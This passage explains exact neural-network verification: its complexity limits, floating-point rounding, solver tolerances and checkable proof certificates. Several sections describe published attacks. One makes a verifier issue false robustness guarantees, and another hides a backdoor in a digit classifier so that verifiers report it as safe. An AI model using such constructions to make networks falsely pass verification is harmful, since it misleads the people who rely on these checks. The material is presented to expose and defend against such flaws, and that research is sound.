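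The hard networks in the proofs are also unlike most trained ones. A graph with 1,000 vertices and 250,000 edges becomes a clique network with 753,000 hidden neurons. The 1,000 vertex numbers have 500,500 pairwise sums, counting each number added to itself. These sums must all be different, so the largest vertex number is at least 250,000. If all the inputs are rescaled by the same factor to run from 0 to 1, the vertex spikes have slopes of at least 2 million. Training that penalises large weights or steep slopes would discourage such a network.

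No theorem in these papers identifies a property that training produces and that guarantees a short exact computation. In the experiments with ExLipBaB, the computation was short for some networks and long for others, even among small networks.

Verification is fixed-parameter tractable in u, the number of neurons that simple bounds leave undecided, however many inputs or layers the network has. There are at most 2^u patterns to check, so verification takes at most 2^u·poly(S) steps.

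The hardness results apply to every complete verifier, including those that never list the pieces. Mixed-integer solvers and α,β-CROWN can be much faster than enumeration on many networks, but they cannot run in polynomial time on every network if P ≠ NP. Incomplete methods avoid this limit by sometimes returning "unknown".

A counterexample is a short refutation of a false property, but every true property has a short proof only if NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. A Farkas certificate shows that a single activation pattern is infeasible, but a complete safety proof may need a certificate for each of exponentially many cases. The checkable proofs that the organisers of VNN-COMP want may therefore be far too long for some networks, even if a verifier has answered correctly.

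## What exactness means in floating-point arithmetic

The theorems behind exact methods describe the network as a function on real numbers. The network that runs on a computer computes a slightly different function, because the computer rounds the result of most additions and multiplications. The verifier rounds too, and its solver accepts points that violate an inequality by less than a small tolerance. The solver's answer can therefore be wrong about both the real-valued network and the executed one.

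Most software stores numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20. Computing from left to right gives 0, because 10^20 + 2020 rounds back to 10^20. Computing 10^20 − 10^20 first gives 2020. A running network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the software adds numbers, and this order differs between libraries and processors.

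### Thin pieces and solver tolerances

Suppose we change the third bias of the example network from −1 to a number b close to zero:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 + b).

Pattern 001 now requires x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ −b. For b = −10⁻⁸, no input satisfies all three conditions. For b = 10⁻⁸, the pattern's piece is a triangle with two sides of length 10⁻⁸. The gradient there is (−2, −2), so the global Euclidean Lipschitz constant is 2√2 ≈ 2.83. Without the triangle, the constant is √5 ≈ 2.24.

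The largest margin t by which all three inequalities hold is b/3, or about ±3×10⁻⁹. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ cannot reliably determine the sign of t. If the program accepts the pattern for both networks, it reports 2.83 both times, which is too large for the first network. If it rejects the pattern for both, it reports 2.24 both times, which is too small for the second.

The two possible errors affect the results in opposite directions:

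| Error | Reachable set | Robustness radius | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a real piece | may lack outputs | may be too large | may be too small |
| Accepting an empty pattern | may contain extra outputs | may be too small | may be too large |

Dropping a nonempty piece is more dangerous than accepting an empty pattern, because it can make the network look safer than it is. Accepting an empty pattern can produce a false counterexample, but we can detect this by running the network on that input.

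The triangle barely affects the reachable set, since f stays between −2×10⁻⁸ and 0 there. In general, if every point of a dropped piece is within r of a piece we keep, and L is the true Lipschitz constant, each missing output is within L·r of one we have. This is reassuring only if the network is not very steep. For example, the network

10⁸·[ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 10⁻⁸) + ReLU(x − 2×10⁻⁸)]

is zero except for a spike of height 1 just to the right of x = 0. The spike consists of two pieces, each 10⁻⁸ wide. If we drop them, the reachable set of [−1, 1] shrinks from [0, 1] to the single value 0, and the Lipschitz constant falls from 10⁸ to 0. With a decision threshold of 1/2, the input −0.3 has a radius of about 0.3, but the program would find no decision boundary at all. A neighbour walk that starts on the left and discards thin pieces would also never reach the inputs to the right of the spike.

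The effect of a tolerance also depends on how we scale the network's weights and biases. If we multiply the first layer's weights and biases by a million and divide the output weights by a million, the function stays the same. But in the triangle example, t becomes about ±0.003, which the solver can easily distinguish from zero unless it rescales the inequalities itself.

### Strict inequalities in LipBaB

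LipBaB, the branch-and-bound algorithm for Lipschitz constants, excludes the borders between pieces by requiring z > 0 for active neurons and z < 0 for inactive ones. In the earlier network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the pattern with both neurons active gave the false slope of 2. The strict conditions rule it out because x > 0 and −x > 0 contradict each other.

However, linear-program solvers do not enforce strict inequalities. Bhowmick and colleagues used the solver GLPK with its default tolerance of 10⁻⁷, and they acknowledge that it may, in very rare cases, accept an infeasible pattern. LipBaB could then report a constant that is too large. Requiring z ≥ 10⁻⁶ for active neurons and z ≤ −10⁻⁶ for inactive ones would exclude the borders between pieces, but it would also exclude some real pieces, which could make the reported constant too small.

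### False guarantees for executed networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for false robustness claims by MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find an image within the permitted distance with a margin of almost zero. They changed that image's pixels by random amounts of up to 2×10⁻⁷ at a time until the executed network misclassified it.

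They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing convolutional layers in PyTorch, 320 cases in total, and found a misclassified image in 82. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, was used in 64 cases and accounted for 32 of the 82. Some searches failed because the verifier ran out of time.

MIPVerify's claims may have been true of the real-valued network in these cases, since the search only required the network as executed to fail. Jia and Rinard chose inputs where the smallest margin was close to zero, so the experiment does not show how often rounding invalidates claims about ordinary images.

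The same paper shows that the executed network is not exactly affine within a piece. When Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by up to 10⁻⁶, the outputs fluctuated irregularly, although no neuron switched. The executed network may therefore have no useful Lipschitz constant. If rounding changes the output by 10⁻⁶ between two inputs that are 10⁻⁸ apart, the constant must be at least 100, however small the real-valued network's constant is.

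We can still use the real-valued network's constant L if we know that rounding never changes the lead over a rival class by more than e. If the computed lead at x0 is m, the real-valued network's lead there is at least m − e. That lead shrinks by at most L·d over a distance d, and rounding can reduce the computed lead by up to another e. The executed network therefore keeps its class at every distance below (m − 2e)/L. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certifying executed networks with Lipschitz constants.

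### A network built to mislead the verifier

Rounding can also make a verifier badly wrong about the real-valued network. Zombori and colleagues constructed a small network with one input x between 0 and 1. With one choice of their parameters, its first three neurons compute

A = ReLU(x − 1/2), B = ReLU(1 − 3A), C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1), with ω = 10^17.

For x ≤ 1/2, B is 1 and C is ω − ω + 1 = 1. Just above 1/2, C falls to 0 and the network changes class, so the input 0.75 has a robustness radius of about 0.25. The executed network also gives C = 1 for x ≤ 1/2 if it adds the bias last. But a solver that computes ω + 1 − ω gets 0 and reports that the class never changes.

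Zombori and colleagues tried 500 values for the slope of B and 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for every combination with each of three solvers. The huge weights are easy to notice, but when the researchers spread ω over 20 or 50 layers with moderate weights, MIPVerify still gave the wrong answer in most cases at ω = 2^54 and in all cases at larger values.

They also used this construction to hide a backdoor in a network that classifies handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its prediction, so a 3 becomes a 4. Changing any test image by a distance of at most 0.1 can trigger the backdoor, so the true error rate under attack was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

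Other complete verifiers were also affected, according to tests that Zombori and colleagues describe as preliminary. nnenum, the fast star-set tool, wrongly certified 180 of 980 images on the network with the backdoor and returned "unknown" for the other 800. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals, gave the correct answer on the small network but could not process the larger one.

Their defence is to change every weight randomly by up to one part in a billion. This hardly affects an ordinary network, but it stops the two large terms in C from cancelling. The backdoor stops working in about half of cases, and in the other half the verifier can usually detect it. After one such change that left the backdoor working, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The defence does not rule out other attacks that exploit rounding.

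Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than needed does not guarantee protection against rounding problems without a proven bound on the error. For the small network above, the verifier accepted a radius of 1 when the true radius was 0.25, an error too large for a small margin to cover.

Incomplete verifiers often have slack because their bounds are loose. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. But Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN gave a false guarantee. CROWN combines consecutive layers in which every neuron is active, so its rounding errors differ from those of the separate layers.

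### Rational arithmetic, outward rounding and quantisation

Every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a verifier can treat the stored weights as fractions and calculate without rounding. It must use the stored values because a weight written as 0.1 is stored in double precision as 3602879701896397/2^55, which is slightly more than 1/10.

Jia and Rinard list three obstacles to rational mixed-integer programming. It may be too slow for neural networks. The bounds used to set up the program must also be exact, or the solver starts from an incorrect problem. Finally, the result applies only to a network that is itself run in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that supports this.

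Outward rounding is faster. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the true value. Neighbouring double-precision numbers near 10^17 are 16 apart, so outward rounding gives the interval [0, 16] for 10^17 + 1 − 10^17. This interval contains the true value, 1, so the verifier cannot conclude that C is always 0. However, the analysis is no longer exact, and the verifier may have to return "unknown" when the true margin is very small.

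To cover the executed network too, the bounds must include its rounding errors. For a sum of n products computed the ordinary way, the error is at most about n·u·S whatever the order of addition, where u is the largest relative rounding error and S is the sum of the products' absolute values. In single precision, u is about 6×10⁻⁸, so with n = 1,000 and S = 100 the bound is about 0.006. This bound does not cover methods such as Winograd convolution, which calculate different intermediate values. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend stating which implementations a verifier's guarantees cover.

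Another option is to change the network so that floating-point errors can be corrected. If all weights and neuron outputs are multiples of fixed step sizes, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of some step s. If the error in a computed sum is less than s/2, rounding that sum to the nearest multiple of s recovers the exact value. Jia and Rinard note that the training and verification of such quantised networks had been studied much less than those of ordinary networks.

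### Certificates that a separate program can check

A verifier can search for a proof with ordinary floating-point arithmetic if it exports the proof in fractions, as Gokavarapu proposes, because the separate checker's result does not depend on how the proof was found.

For each activation pattern, the inequalities form a system Av ≤ b. The vector v can contain the inputs and also the neurons' inputs and outputs. The scheme has two kinds of certificate, both of which are lists of non-negative multipliers y:

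- A Farkas certificate satisfies yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0. It proves that the system has no solution.
- An entailment certificate satisfies yᵀA = cᵀ and yᵀb ≤ τ. It proves that every solution satisfies c·v ≤ τ.

In the thin-triangle example with b = −10⁻⁸, adding the three conditions of pattern 001 gives 0 ≤ −10⁻⁸, which is a contradiction in exact arithmetic no matter how small the number is. For b = 10⁻⁸, the exact point x1 = x2 = −b/3 satisfies all three conditions strictly, which proves that the piece exists. Establishing an exact Lipschitz constant requires both kinds of evidence, because we must prove that no piece is steeper and find a point inside a piece that attains the constant.

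An entailment certificate can cover many patterns at once if it uses the triangle relaxation. For the original example network on [−1, 2]², let h1, h2 and h3 be the outputs of the three neurons. Four inequalities are enough to prove f ≤ 2:

| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| h1 − (2/3)·x1 ≤ 2/3 | 1 |
| h2 − (2/3)·x2 ≤ 2/3 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 − h3 ≤ 1 | 2/3 |
| −h3 ≤ 0 | 4/3 |

If we multiply each row by its multiplier and add the results, x1 and x2 cancel and we get h1 + h2 − 2·h3 ≤ 2. The left side is f, so this proves f ≤ 2 on the whole box without splitting any neuron.

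A floating-point solver might return 0.667 and 1.333 for the last two multipliers. The terms then don't cancel exactly, so the checker would reject the certificate. We can try to recover the correct fractions, or bound the small leftover terms using the limits of the box. The second method still proves f ≤ 2.001 here.

To refute the strict inequality f > 2 with a Farkas certificate, we would have to replace it with f ≥ 2, which has a solution because the maximum of f is exactly 2. We could refute f ≥ 2 + ε, but that would prove only f < 2 + ε. The entailment certificate proves f ≤ 2 directly.

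When a system of linear inequalities in d variables has no solution, some Farkas certificate uses at most d + 1 of them. If we write a pattern's inequalities in terms of the inputs alone, an ACAS Xu network has d = 5, so six multipliers are enough to prove that an infeasible pattern is infeasible. But the coefficients for later layers are then sums of products of many weights, and writing them as exact fractions can take very many digits. Keeping the neurons' values as variables makes the fractions shorter but increases d.

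*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one certificate grows in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the fractions. The checker must also confirm that the certificates cover every case, and the number of cases can still be exponential. Both papers give small worked examples rather than performance measurements, so they do not show whether complete proofs are practical for realistic networks.

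### Verifiers that produce proofs

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), when a verifier produces proofs, users need to trust a much simpler checker instead of a large, heavily optimised program. Marabou can produce proofs but checks them with part of its own program, and the paper argues for an external checker that is itself proven sound. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports a first certified proof checker for neural network verification, but says more verifiers need to support such checking.

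Recent work makes the proofs shorter and easier to exchange. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a solver for logical formulas and writes the proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an independent checker can read. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of test cases. It also uses partial proofs to rule out combinations of neuron states, which speeds up its search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens the proofs by removing intermediate results that the verifier stored but the final proof does not need.

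These checks are not yet standard, even in tools built for formal proofs. Vehicle sends questions about a network to a verifier and passes the answers to a theorem prover, which can use them in a proof about a whole system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) reports that the theorem prover still accepts the verifier's answers without checking them. The paper leaves proof checking to future work.

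A correct proof in exact arithmetic means we don't have to trust the solver's rounding and tolerances, but it normally covers the network as computed with real numbers, not its floating-point execution. If we also prove that rounding changes the output by at most e, then a proof that the real-valued output f is at most 2 guarantees that the executed output is at most 2 + e.
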